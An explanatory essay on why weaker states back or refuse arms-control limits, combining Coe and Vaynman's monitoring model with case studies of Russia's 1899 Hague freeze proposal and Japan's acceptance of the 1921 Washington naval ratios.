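# Why weaker states back limits on stronger rivals, and what they learn from treaties

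## What a weaker state can gain from a treaty, and what it risks

Arms control means regulating military capability by agreement between states. An agreement may cap the number of weapons each side holds, ban one type, keep forces out of a region or forbid tests. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025), a study of treaties on non-nuclear weapons, reports that rivals have signed such agreements since at least the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

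It seems natural that the side losing an arms race would be more eager to stop it. Here, a state is losing, or "weaker", if it is behind in the capability that the treaty would limit, even if it is ahead in everything else. A country with the larger army can therefore be the weaker state in talks about battleships.

A weaker state might want a treaty for two reasons. The treaty may restrain the rival more than the state itself (the constraint motive), and its reports, inspections or sensors may reveal what the rival has or is doing (the information motive). States already watch each other without permission, through spies, satellites, intercepted messages and newspapers. This is called unilateral monitoring. Cooperative monitoring needs the help of the observed state, which admits inspectors, permits overflights or hands over data. The information motive therefore matters mainly where cooperative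 monitoring would add to what unilateral monitoring already reveals. Verification means using either kind of monitoring to judge whether a party is keeping its commitments.

Yet states that were behind have often refused limits, and sometimes the leading state proposed them. The same puzzle now arises with advanced AI, where China trails the United States and any agreed limit would have to suit both.

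### The arithmetic of a freeze

Suppose the leader has 100 weapons and adds 10 a year, while the follower has 80 and adds 6. If both stop today, the gap stays at 20. If both keep building for ten years, the leader has 200 and the follower 140. The gap triples to 60, and the follower goes from having 80 per cent as many weapons as the leader to 70 per cent. In its simplest form, the constraint motive is the follower's willingness to give up 60 future weapons in a ten-year freeze because the leader gives up 100.

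The result depends heavily on the follower's rate of building. Here are three rates, with everything else as before:

| Follower adds per year | Gap after ten years | Follower's total as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 70% |
| 9 | 30 | 85% |
| 12 | 0 | 100% |

If the follower adds 12 a year, it reaches parity, meaning rough equality in the limited capability, and a freeze today would prevent that. If it adds 9 a year, whether a freeze looks worthwhile depends on the measure. The gap grows from 20 to 30, which makes a freeze look attractive, but the follower's total also rises from 80 to 85 per cent of the leader's, which makes it look like a mistake. Admirals planning for a clash of fleets tend to think in ratios. For a nuclear force, what matters is how many warheads would survive an attack, and neither the gap nor the ratio measures that.

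So the follower's interest in a freeze depends more on the position it expects to hold than on its current one. Lippert makes the same point about European treaties. A weaker state may accept the existing balance in peacetime if it expects to weaken further without an agreement, or if it fears attack. Such expectations are hard to form. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* presents a model of the hawks' view, in which races arise when two states have a conflict of interest and there is doubt about whether at least one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending. A struggling follower therefore takes a risk by pressing for a freeze, because doing so may show the leader that it can't keep up for long.

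In the first example, the leader gives up more weapons than it denies its rival, so its reasons for signing also need explaining. The obvious one is to save money. In Lippert's account, a peacetime agreement lets the stronger state stay strong without paying for an arms race, while the weaker state gets some assurance that its rival will not force it to keep competing. Ideally, the weaker state also gets a rival that feels secure enough not to attack.

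### Reasons to refuse

A freeze makes a weaker state's inferiority permanent, or at least legitimizes it. The United States made this argument in 1982. At a press conference on 31 March, President Ronald Reagan said that on balance the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority" and that a nuclear freeze would be disadvantageous to the United States, even dangerous (Reagan Library 1982). Two weeks earlier, during the dispute over medium-range missiles, his administration had dismissed a freeze offer from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The administration said in a statement that the offer "seeks to legitimize Soviet superiority" and complained that a freeze would stop American deployments (Reagan Library).

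It is unclear whether the United States was actually behind. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reported the Soviet advantage as the president's claim, and noted that his recent predecessors had said nothing so strong. But the complaint about deployments fits the bottom row of the table, where a state that believes it is behind gives up the new missiles it has on the way without closing the gap.

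The weaker state also risks having the stronger one set the terms. Lippert argues that stronger states have much more bargaining power over the framework of an agreement because they can threaten a rival that holds out for a better balance. Of the 29 European agreements in that study, 22 left the military balance unchanged and none made the inferior side superior, though in three the stronger party gave up its lead for parity. These figures need some care because the set includes peace settlements that victors imposed on defeated states and leaves out every proposal that a weaker state rejected. An unchanged balance also doesn't mean that the weaker side gained nothing. In the freeze example, the follower wants to keep the balance as it is on the day of signing because the alternative is worse.

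Inspectors who can confirm what a state has can also see what it lacks, and a weak state may owe some of its safety to a rival's ignorance of those gaps. Strong states can share this worry. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) recounts that Britain's Admiralty, then among the strongest navies in the world, opposed inspection in 1932 partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The risk is larger for a state that is weak overall. If inspection applies to both sides, the clause that lets the weaker state learn about its rival also opens its own bases and factories to that rival.

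### Disarmament, stability and advantage

Much of the literature on arms control treats a treaty as a cooperative act, which leaves little room for the motive of constraining a rival. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, traces this outlook to the theorists of around 1960, who held that even hostile states share important interests in military policy, above all in avoiding a war that neither wants. Jervis also observed that any theory of arms control meant to make war less likely has to rest on a theory of what causes war. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, builds on that remark by sorting the field according to beliefs about the causes of war, and finds that people who disagree about those causes want different things from a treaty.

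Those who blame arms makers, military establishments and the habits of thought around them want disarmament. They value cuts in weapons partly for their effect on the institutions that produce them, and they will accept a narrow treaty as one step in a long process.

Others blame particular weapons, especially ones that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and their aim is stability. They would restrict fast, accurate missiles that threaten the other side's forces but not submarines that can survive an attack. Stability can give a leading state a reason to want its rival's forces safe, since a state that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has a motive to use them early. This conclusion is uncomfortable, and Jervis notes that the early American writers rarely went so far as to say that the United States would be better off if Soviet forces were hard to destroy.

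Those who blame aggressive states seek advantage through agreements that bind the dangerous state more tightly than the trustworthy one. The limits can be unequal, or they can be equal but cover a technology in which the rival is better placed. A weaker state that wants to constrain a stronger rival is also seeking advantage. Maurer mostly describes advantage as a goal of powers that are content with the existing order and want to keep a military lead, but the method works just as well for a state that is behind, which can propose an equal ban on the leader's best weapon.

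A state's motive for signing such a treaty affects how long the treaty is likely to last. Supporters of stability tend to regard limits as permanent because they think the weapon itself is dangerous. Supporters of advantage use a treaty to put off a competition until circumstances improve, after which they no longer need it, so a weaker state that signs to slow its rival may well want to be released once it has caught up.

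Advantage seems to require a loser, which makes it odd that anyone signs. Maurer collects four explanations from the literature:

- A state that wants stability may fall for a bad bargain.
- A leader in political trouble at home may need an agreement badly enough to accept poor terms.
- The two sides may each gain an edge in a different field.
- They may read the future differently, so that each expects the same clause to favour itself.

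The last of these fits the freeze example best. If the follower believes it can sustain 6 weapons a year and the leader believes the follower will soon manage 12, each will think it has stopped the other at a good moment.

Critics of the advantage school doubt that anyone can tell in advance which states are dangerous. They also dispute how much a margin of superiority is worth, particularly once both sides have nuclear weapons, and some hold that treaties merely ratify the existing balance. Coe and Vaynman argue, on different grounds, that even a government determined to stay superior should prefer a treaty that preserves its lead and saves it money, so the desire for superiority cannot by itself explain why states fail to agree.

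### Coe and Vaynman's model

Arming is wasteful in the same way as war. It costs a great deal, and the two sides could in principle negotiate the settlement that arming would have produced and save the expense. The usual explanation for why they don't is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman consider this explanation incomplete, because a state that wants its rival to believe it can let the rival inspect its arms. They use a model to explain why states so often don't allow this.

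In the model, state A monitors state B, which might arm. In each period, they divide a disputed stake worth 1, and every period follows the same sequence.

1. A either takes costly action against B or offers a division of the stake. The action might be invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or a build-up of A's own. The model treats them alike, since all of them cost A something and all aim to preserve its power relative to B.
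2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B has accepted, it decides whether to invest in arms, at a price and with some chance of success.
4. Success becomes public at once, and A has to offer B more from then on. If the attempt fails, A may still learn of it, with a higher probability when B is open than when B is closed. A can miss cheating but never gets a false alarm.

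With no agreement in place, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or fights. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that B stays closed because openness would hurt it in a war, and A would exploit that weakness by attacking or by offering less. B isn't trying to keep its arming secret, since both sides already know about it. A state can therefore refuse inspectors even when it isn't hiding what they came to look for.

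Now let the two make a closed deal, one that relies on unilateral monitoring alone. B promises not to arm and A promises a more generous division. If A catches B cheating, both go back to life without an agreement. Such a deal is possible if and only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,[W_n^B - V_p^B]$$

where

- $\delta$ is the discount factor, the weight that each side puts on the next period relative to this one;
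- $\lambda$ is the chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds;
- $\tau_c$ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt while B is closed;
- $S$ is the surplus, meaning the total value of the stake over time, $1/(1-\delta)$, minus what A and B would together get without a deal;
- $k$ is the cost to B of one period's investment;
- $W_n^B$ is the value to B of being newly armed;
- $V_p^B$ is the value to B of the punishment, here the return to no deal.

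The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is its expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming. The left-hand side is the most that A can threaten to take away. A cannot reward B with more than the whole surplus, because A would then do better to leave the treaty, and it can withdraw the reward only if it learns of the cheating. That happens if the weapon works, with probability $\lambda$, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, with probability $\tau_c(1-\lambda)$.

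Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Let the discount factor be 0.9, the chance of success 0.1, the cost of arming 0.1, the gain from arming ($W_n^B - V_p^B$) 5 and the surplus 0.5. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.35. The left-hand side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9$\tau_c$) × 0.5, which comes to 0.045 + 0.405$\tau_c$. So the deal needs

$$0.045 + 0.405\,\tau_c \ge 0.35, \qquad \tau_c \ge 0.75 \text{ approximately.}$$

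In every period, A must have about a three-in-four chance of catching an attempt that has not yet worked. Even then, if B cheated persistently, it would still get its weapon before being caught about 13 per cent of the time. Those poor odds are just enough to tempt B because the prize is ten times the surplus.

Small changes in these numbers can greatly change the required detection rate. If the chance of success rises from 0.10 to 0.12, with the other numbers fixed, the required rate rises to about 0.97. If the gain from arming falls from 5 to 4, it drops to about 0.53. Coe and Vaynman give an example of the second case. Holding a technically capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because the first few weapons change the balance much more than the hundred-and-first does. Negotiators worry about the same quantities when they discuss breakout,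 a rapid move past an agreed limit before the other side can respond.

The size of the surplus matters as much as the spying. With these numbers, the surplus is near 0.5 if A would otherwise have let B arm in peace, because the treaty then saves only the cost of B's programme. The surplus is larger if the alternative is war or an arms race between the two. With a surplus of 1, A needs to catch only about a third of failed attempts.

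### Why openness can defeat the deal

If A's own intelligence is inadequate, B can offer an open deal, which adds cooperative monitoring and raises the detection rate from $\tau_c$ to $\tau_o$. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring had no side effects, some level short of perfect would be enough to support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The proof assumes that periods are short, so that little arming can happen before A can react.

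But inspectors learn other things. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also shows how one might attack the base. Let $W_o^A$ stand for what A could expect from war or an arms race against a B that has opened up. An open deal has to pass a version of the earlier test, with $\tau_o$ in place of $\tau_c$ and the punishments adjusted for B's exposure, and then a second one:

$$1 + \delta W_o^A - k + \delta\,[\lambda W_n^B + (1-\lambda)V_c^B] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

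Here $V_c^B$ is what B gets without a deal. A may now be tempted to attack while B is exposed, and B may be tempted to deny access and start arming. The condition requires a stake large enough to give each side at least as much as it would get by leaving the deal.

Suppose the stake is again worth 10 in total. Without a deal, A would get 6 and B 3.5, and B would get 8.5 if newly armed. The surplus is then still 0.5, and the gain from arming is still 5. With these numbers, the condition caps $W_o^A$ at about 6.1. If what the inspectors learn would make an attack worth more than that to A, the deal fails even if detection improves.

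Under the transparency–security trade-off, monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that the other side can exploit. A deal must make B open enough to convince A that B is complying, without exposing so much that B is unsafe. If the trade-off is steep, no level of openness does both. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after 1990, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in two centuries.

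How much a state must reveal to prove it is complying depends partly on the weapon. A ban on producing fissile material, the fuel of a nuclear bomb, involves a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning existing material into bombs could mean searching many military bases for a small, quick activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing. It also depends on the state. An inspection reveals little in a country where private firms own the relevant sites and a free press has already reported most of what an inspector might notice, but it may reveal a great deal where the army runs the factories and the government conceals the condition of the economy.

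Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect and report only whether the inspected state has complied, if neither side can bribe or infiltrate it. Better satellites also help, by making inspection unnecessary.

### Either side may be the weaker one

The model doesn't specify which of the two states is weaker. If it is A, then the weaker state is the one that wants to inspect its rival, and the value of the information to A is the amount by which $W_o^A$ exceeds what A could expect from a conflict with a closed B. In the model, though, this gain makes a treaty harder to reach, because the more A would learn about how to fight or outbuild B, the less willing B will be to let it in. A weaker state that wants a treaty chiefly for the information therefore has to settle for less information than would frighten the stronger state.

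If B is the weaker state, it faces the exposure described earlier, and it may also get little in return for its restraint. In the model, A can offer B a larger share of whatever they are disputing, but if A thinks it can simply tolerate B's efforts, there is little surplus to share.

Real rivals usually arm and monitor at the same time, and the appendix extends the model to that case. The surplus from a deal must now be large enough to keep both states from cheating. If both have the numbers used above, and the surplus doubles to 1 because two arms programmes stop instead of one, a closed deal requires each state to detect about three-quarters of the other's failed attempts, as before. The two rates can differ, but not by much. If one state's rate falls to 0.6 because it has fewer satellites and poorer spies, the other's must rise to about 0.99. If the weaker rate falls below about 0.6, a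 closed deal is impossible even if the other state detects every failed attempt.

A state that is behind its rival in both weapons and surveillance will therefore tend to need cooperative monitoring more than the rival does. Whether it can get that monitoring depends on both governments, since Coe and Vaynman show that a severe enough trade-off on either side is enough to rule out an open deal.

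## Russia's proposal to freeze armaments, 1898–1899

On 24 August 1898 Count Mikhail Muraviev, Russia's foreign minister, gave the foreign envoys in St Petersburg a circular in which Tsar Nicholas II proposed a conference to halt the growth of armaments. Delegates from 26 states met at The Hague the following May. Russia resembled a weaker state seeking a freeze in that it was behind in field guns and short of money, but it also had a very large army. At the conference, its delegates asked for a freeze on troop numbers and military budgets and said little about guns.

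### From guns to soldiers

Field guns of the period jolted backwards with every shot, so their crews had to aim them again each time. In the mid-1890s French army engineers built a brake that absorbed the recoil and kept the carriage still, which allowed about twenty rounds a minute. France secretly began mass-producing the new 75mm gun in 1897. Russia's War Ministry mistakenly thought that Germany had a quick-firing gun too. Stevenson (2018), in *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*, points out that the German gun of 1896 still jumped when fired and managed only five to nine rounds a minute. Austria-Hungary, Russia's rival, only added a tail spur to its existing gun.

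In February 1898 War Minister Aleksey Kuropatkin briefed the Tsar on the French and German weapons. He estimated that new guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles, nearly £14 million at the time, and Austria-Hungary 100 million. Russia was already spending heavily on its navy and in East Asia, and loans were getting harder to obtain. So Kuropatkin suggested that the two empires agree to put off new artillery for ten years. Russia's field guns fired one round a minute, and he told Muraviev that the two countries could ban guns that fired more than three.

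The wish to constrain a stronger rival played only a small part here. Neither empire had the new guns, and a pause would have kept it that way. Kuropatkin wanted to avoid a race that he expected would cost Russia more than it would cost its rival.

Muraviev thought the plan, a pact between two powers, would leave both at a disadvantage against everybody else, and he expected Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, to resist it. He also thought it almost impossible to stop an invention from spreading. The proposal shifted to troop numbers and budgets, which seemed more promising because they would be easier to monitor. A cap on them might also favour Russia, which was ahead in troop numbers, with an already large standing army, but behind in the capability the original plan covered.

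Finance Minister Sergei Witte's role is less clear. According to EBSCO's reference article on the conference, Witte decided that a ten-year moratorium could bring the leading military states down to Russia's level, which would fully fit the constraint motive. Stevenson, who draws on Russian documents that include Kuropatkin's diary, traces the ten-year pause to Kuropatkin instead. Witte appears later in Stevenson's account, assuring the Germans that Russia could afford to rearm.

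Nicholas had convictions of his own. He had met Ivan Bloch and had been reading his book *The War of the Future*, which argued that a modern war would bankrupt nations and leave no side victorious. Hucker (2015), in *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*, treats the book as the inspiration for the circular. Stevenson gives more weight to Russia's interests, and adds that the Foreign Ministry hoped a peaceable reputation would make it easier to expand in East Asia. Nikolaev and Pavlova (2025), in *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative*, warmly admire the Tsar's diplomacy. They list Russia's economic lag among the causes, but also stress the Tsar's personal role at a time when, according to one historian, Russia had no systematic foreign policy.

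Money probably prompted the proposal, since the discussion began with a cost estimate six months before the circular. But money doesn't explain why Nicholas persisted. In the summer of 1898 the War Ministry decided that Russia had to have quick-firing guns after all, and the conference still went ahead.

By then the Tsar's uncle, Grand Duke Alexei, was arguing that Russia could afford the expense, and Nicholas agreed that it must not look unable to keep up. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany concluded that Russia could not keep up, and dismissed the proposal as an attempt to relieve a heavy drain on Russian resources.

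### The terms and the German reply

The American delegate Holls (1900), in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, prints the terms that Colonel Gilinsky presented for Russia on 23 June 1899.

| | Armies | Navies |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years | Three years |
| Frozen | Number of troops in peacetime; military budget | Total naval budget |
| Left out | Colonial troops | Types of ship |
| Published in advance | Nothing | Total tonnage of planned warships; number of officers and crews; spending on coastal fortifications, docks and arsenals |

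Russia also wanted the powers to settle, if possible, how many troops each would keep in peacetime.

The proposal's cap on troops would have stopped armies from growing, but its cap on naval budgets would still have let navies add ships every year. The naval cap would therefore have done little to restrain Britain, which spent the most and would have kept widening its lead over Russia, much as the leader does in the freeze arithmetic when both sides keep building. The naval part of the proposal also called for advance notice of tonnage and crews, the only provision that fits the information motive, but this relied on each government's own word.

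Gilinsky denied that Russia had any selfish interest. He said it called up fewer than 30 per cent of its young men, while other states took at least twice that share, so Russia was well short of its maximum. This is compatible with Muraviev's calculation if Russia had men to spare but not the money to arm them. On 27 June Gilinsky added an exemption for Russia's troops in Central Asia and the Amur region, which would count as colonial and have no limit on their numbers. The freeze would then have applied to the armies facing each other in Europe and left Russia free to add troops in the regions where it was expanding.

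General Gross von Schwarzhoff answered for Germany at the same meeting. He said that taxes were not crushing the German people, that their wealth was growing every year, and that they saw military service as a patriotic duty. He also argued that a state could leave its peacetime numbers alone and still become much stronger, because an army's strength also depended on length of service, the training of reserves, fortresses and railways. He objected to exempting colonial troops because some territories outside a country lay so close to it that their garrisons would certainly join a European war, and because countries overseas could hardly limit their own armies if the colonial troops that threatened them had no limit. German law also provided for the army to keep growing until 1902 or 1903.

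Gilinsky conceded that a country with poor railways needs a larger army, and thought the powers could find a way around the German law. The Spectator reported that the delegates had sat "thunderstruck" during Schwarzhoff's speech and that the project was already understood to be dead. The committee still voted 17 to 2, with three abstentions, to refer the proposals to experts. Germany and Austria-Hungary voted against.

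On 30 June the military experts, who came from eight countries, reported back. All except Gilinsky agreed that it would be very difficult to fix troop numbers without regulating the rest of each country's defences, and no less difficult to regulate those by treaty. The naval experts came to a similar conclusion about budgets.

### What the conference adopted

Instead of a freeze, the delegates unanimously passed a nonbinding resolution by Léon Bourgeois of France, which described a limit on military spending as greatly desirable for humanity.

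The conference also produced three conventions and three declarations, listed in The Encyclopedia of War's *Hague Conventions (1899, 1907)* (2011). The conventions covered the peaceful settlement of disputes, the laws of war on land, and the extension of the Geneva rules to war at sea. The first created the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which Hucker considers the conference's most lasting result. The court could not compel a government to bring a dispute.

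The declarations banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, bullets that expand in the body and, for five years, the dropping of explosives from balloons. Gas shells and bombing from the air were still mostly undeveloped, so states gave up little by renouncing them. But Britain used expanding bullets in colonial wars, so the declaration against them came closest to restraining a stronger power. Britain opposed it and did not sign in 1899.

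Russia also tried to freeze some weapons technology directly. For instance, it asked states not to adopt more powerful gunpowder. Captain Crozier of the United States replied that a stronger powder might burn at a lower temperature and make rifles last longer, so a ban could cost governments money. Holls reports that the experts rejected the proposal unanimously.

### Why the freeze failed

Few governments took the Tsar's appeal at face value. Hucker finds that the Kaiser's view was widely shared in European foreign ministries. The British War Office wanted to be sure that the conference wasn't a ruse to weaken the Royal Navy and let a coalition challenge it. In January 1899 The Spectator singled out a Viennese newspaper's theory that Russia must be expecting war soon because it was so anxious to prevent one.

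Suspicion of Russia was too common to explain how states voted. Britain and France had misgivings too, but still voted to send the proposals to the experts. This committed them to nothing, and, as Global Maritime History remarks of the original invitation, no nation wanted to be the one to say no. Sweden's vote against the freeze is a better test, because its delegate, Baron de Bildt, professed deep sympathy with the Tsar's aims. The Swedish army was partway through replacing a system that was largely two centuries old, and Bildt said that Sweden could not agree to keep it for even five more years. Sweden refused because the freeze would have locked in its inferiority, not because of Russia's motives.

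Other weak states reached different conclusions. Bulgaria and Serbia supported Russia, and the Bulgarian delegate said armed peace was ruinous, above all for small countries. The United States treated the matter as Europe's business. In *Mr. Day to Mr. Hitchcock*, written in September 1898, Secretary of State Day said that American forces, even at war with Spain, were doubtless far smaller than the main European powers would accept in peacetime. Because the United States was so far behind and not trying to catch up, it had little reason to care where the limit was set.

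The great powers' interests explain more of their behaviour than suspicion does. Germany could afford the increases it had already planned, and a five-year freeze would have cancelled them. French leaders feared that Russia meant to deprive them of the 75mm gun and with it a chance to retake Alsace-Lorraine, which France had lost to Germany in 1871. Kuropatkin had to go to Paris and assure them that Russia wanted limits rather than disarmament.

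Austria and Britain fit this explanation less well. According to the Spectator, the Austrians would benefit most from a freeze, and Kuropatkin estimated that they would save 100 million roubles on guns alone, yet their newspapers called it unpractical. Perhaps the Austrians were following Germany. By Coe and Vaynman's argument, Britain should have welcomed the naval budget freeze, which would have saved it money while preserving its lead. Yet Britain ruled out arms reductions almost immediately. The circular of August 1898 had raised a possible reduction, but in June 1899 Russia proposed only a halt. Suspicion of a ruse may have influenced Britain more than the terms did.

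Verification played a small part in the debate. Auguste Beernaert of Belgium, who chaired the committee, asked at the outset how states would fix and verify the numbers, but Holls records no answer. The experts objected that troop numbers meant little on their own, not that states would lie about them.

Cheating would probably have become a problem if the talks had gone further. Muraviev favoured limiting budgets partly because they seemed easy to monitor, but France was paying to produce the 75mm from an account officially meant for demolishing the fortifications of Paris. Stevenson puts the sum at 226 million francs. A ban on fast-firing guns would have faced the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors would have needed to see the guns at work to verify it, and a close look at the 75mm might have revealed how its brake worked. France seems to have kept that secret even from Russia,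 its ally.

Russia had also lost interest in its original idea, restraint on quick-firing guns. It left them off the agenda it circulated in January 1899, and Kuropatkin told the French that he could wait no longer and would probably buy guns abroad. Under Gilinsky's terms, Russia would have had to pay for them out of a frozen budget.

Kuropatkin was right that adopting quick-firing guns would strain Russia. Its first models were crude, their successors often broke down, and the army finished re-equipping only after 1911. But Austria-Hungary did worse. Its new gun had a heavy bronze-alloy barrel that tended to warp, and in 1914 its regular infantry divisions typically had 42 field guns each, compared with 54 in a German division. The pause Kuropatkin wanted in 1898 would have spared Austria-Hungary a competition in which Russia did better, despite its difficulties.

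## Japan and the Washington naval limits, 1921–1936

At a conference in Washington that opened in November 1921, the leading naval powers accepted the kind of freeze they had rejected at The Hague. They agreed, with a few exceptions, to stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers, the armoured ships with the biggest guns) for ten years. They also capped the total tonnage of capital ships each could keep, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3, which limited Japan's battle fleet to 60 per cent of America's. Japan accepted this limit when it was behind the United States in capital ships and much further behind in the industry that builds them.

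### The race that the treaty stopped

In 1916 the US Congress authorised 156 warships, 16 of them capital ships. Thomas Buckley reports in a chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) that 15 of the 16 were still unfinished in autumn 1921, some barely begun and others more than four-fifths complete. Japan's "eight-eight" plan called for eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain announced that its fleet would equal or surpass any other.

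Japan could not afford its eight-eight plan for naval expansion. By 1921 the navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget during a postwar recession, while the American navy cost around a tenth of federal revenue. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922*, an American commentary reprinted by Teaching American History, argued that limits might save Japan from ruin, or from going to war early to justify the expense. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and architect of the plan, had conceded in parliament in 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it".

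Funding for new American warships was less certain than it looked from Tokyo. Voters wanted lower taxes, and President Warren Harding's administration doubted that Congress would pay to finish the ships. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap them, along with older vessels, if Britain and Japan made matching cuts. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* (2025) lists the new ships Hughes offered to scrap as 13 under construction and two already launched.

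Japan asked for 10:7 instead of 10:6. Its navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength since 1907 because of how it expected a war to be fought. Both navies expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific and fight one decisive battle near Japan. The Japanese naval staff gathered from intelligence reports, including a confidential war plan that Tokyo obtained in October 1920, that the Americans thought they needed a superiority of at least three to two. At 10:7, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as large as Japan's, which was less than American planners thought they needed, while at 10:6 it would be 1.67 times as large, which was enough.

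| Situation | Japan's capital ships as a share of America's |
|---|---|
| All three countries finish their programmes (estimate for 1928) | 90% |
| Japan's opening demand | 70% |
| The point at which American superiority is three to two | 67% |
| The treaty | 60% |

The gap between 60 and 70 per cent of American tonnage was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Buckley's estimate of 90 per cent, in the top row, is harder to reconcile with the idea that Japan signed to restrain a stronger rival. On that forecast, the treaty reduced Japan's relative strength by a third. Accepting it made sense only if Japan could not finish its building programme, or if the United States would respond by building more.

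### The two Katōs

Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, decided almost at once that Japan had to accept Hughes's ratio. According to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, which draws on Japanese naval papers, Katō reasoned that the First World War had shown that industry and commerce decide long wars. Japan could not match American industry, so no fleet it could afford would make it safe in such a war, and trying to build one would bankrupt it. He concluded that Japan's best defence was to avoid war with the United States through diplomacy and keep a peacetime navy that suited its means, and that accepting a fixed inferiority was better than entering an unlimited naval race.

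Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argued that the United States could manage with a modest peacetime fleet because its factories could switch to building warships once war began, whereas Japan had to win early with the ships it already had. A treaty on peacetime fleets would therefore limit the ships Japan depended on but not America's industrial capacity. He also held that a sovereign state was entitled to parity, so 70 per cent was already a concession, and he saw the American plan as an "unequal treaty" that would replace Japanese supremacy in East Asia with American hegemony.

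Their disagreement depended partly on what they expected Congress to do. If the United States was going to build heavily in peacetime, Japan would fall behind without a treaty, and Katō Tomosaburō was right to accept the 60 per cent ratio. If Congress was going to economise anyway, Japan might have done better to reject the ratio and build what it could. Neither man could know which would happen, but accepting was the safer choice, because wrongly rejecting the ratio could have bankrupted Japan, while wrongly accepting it would have left Japan with fewer battleships.

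Katō Tomosaburō also had the authority to impose his position. His subordinate Katō Kanji had a dissent wired to the naval staff without his knowledge, but Katō Tomosaburō had already secured Tokyo's approval through a separate channel. On the day Japan accepted, Katō Kanji was seen in tears, shouting that for him war with America had begun.

### What Japan got in return

Katō Tomosaburō accepted the 60 per cent ratio in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases in the western Pacific. Article 19 of the treaty barred the United States from strengthening its positions in the Philippines and Guam. Britain and Japan accepted the same restriction on their islands in the region, though it did not cover Japan's home islands or Hawaii.

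He considered these bases more important than the exact ratio, with good reason. A fleet that has crossed the Pacific needs fuel, docks and repairs, so an American navy 1.67 times the size of Japan's would have lost much of its advantage by the time it arrived. Asada concludes that the treaty made an offensive across the Pacific strategically infeasible for either navy. The clause may have restrained the United States more than the tonnage limits did, although Buckley doubts that Congress would have paid for major fortifications in any case.

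Japan also saved money. At the start of the conference, its delegates said they wanted to escape a burden of defence "that stifles our industry" (quoted in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, The National Interest). According to Hattori (2021), in *Japan at War and Peace*, Katō Tomosaburō accepted the limits to curb naval spending and improve relations with the United States.

These gains came with concessions outside the naval treaty. A four-power agreement to consult replaced Japan's alliance with Britain, which had lasted since 1902. Japan returned political control of Shandong province to China but kept some economic rights there, and it agreed to withdraw its troops from Siberia. The United States had insisted on political terms, and its senators voted on the agreement that ended the alliance before they voted on the naval treaty.

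### How American codebreakers helped Hughes

During the talks, Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a secret American office in New York, was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. Yardley later made the bureau famous in a memoir, *The American Black Chamber* (1931). The most valuable telegram, dated 28 November 1921, listed Japan's fallback positions. The delegates were to avoid a clash with the United States and press for a 10:7 ratio. If necessary, they could retreat to 10:6.5, and then to 10:6 with a guarantee about Pacific bases.

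Hughes could therefore refuse to compromise without much fear that Japan would walk out. The intercept may have kept him from settling at 65 per cent, which would have given Japan another 26,000 tons, less than one large battleship. But the intercept probably did not change the basic outcome, because Katō Tomosaburō had already decided that Japan could not reject the plan.

Reading the telegram was unilateral monitoring of a negotiation, and it favoured the stronger state because Hughes learned that he didn't need to grant Japan a 70 per cent ratio. Japan had also gained from spying when it obtained the American war plan, but its navy learned only why that ratio mattered.

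### Why ships were easier to limit than aircraft and armies

The treaty was a closed deal, with no inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain that capital ships suited this arrangement because they were enormous, took years to build and usually stood in open shipyards. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship before long from one source or another. Spies could miss a small excess in a ship's tonnage, but that made little difference, and they would notice a large one. A state that found its rival building an extra battleship would still have time to start one of its own.

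A country could build up its air force without such warning, because factories that made commercial planes could switch to military ones, and in wartime the air force could convert civilian aircraft into bombers. Armies were similarly hard to limit because conscription gave a country trained men outside its standing army. British officials noted that France could draft skilled mechanics from every trade into its air force.

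Inspectors could have dealt with much of this. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied officials supervised German disarmament and had to tell civil aviation from military. Britain and France believed the supervision worked. At the disarmament talks of the early 1930s, France wanted inspections as part of any deal on land or air forces, but Britain refused to be inspected.

The Admiralty's depleted stocks of war material were one reason Britain feared inspection, and the government worried about how an ally would react to them as well as an enemy. Britain had guaranteed France against German attack in the Locarno treaty of 1925. If inspectors exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", the French would see that Britain was in no position to keep its promise, and Britain feared losing the benefit of having made it.

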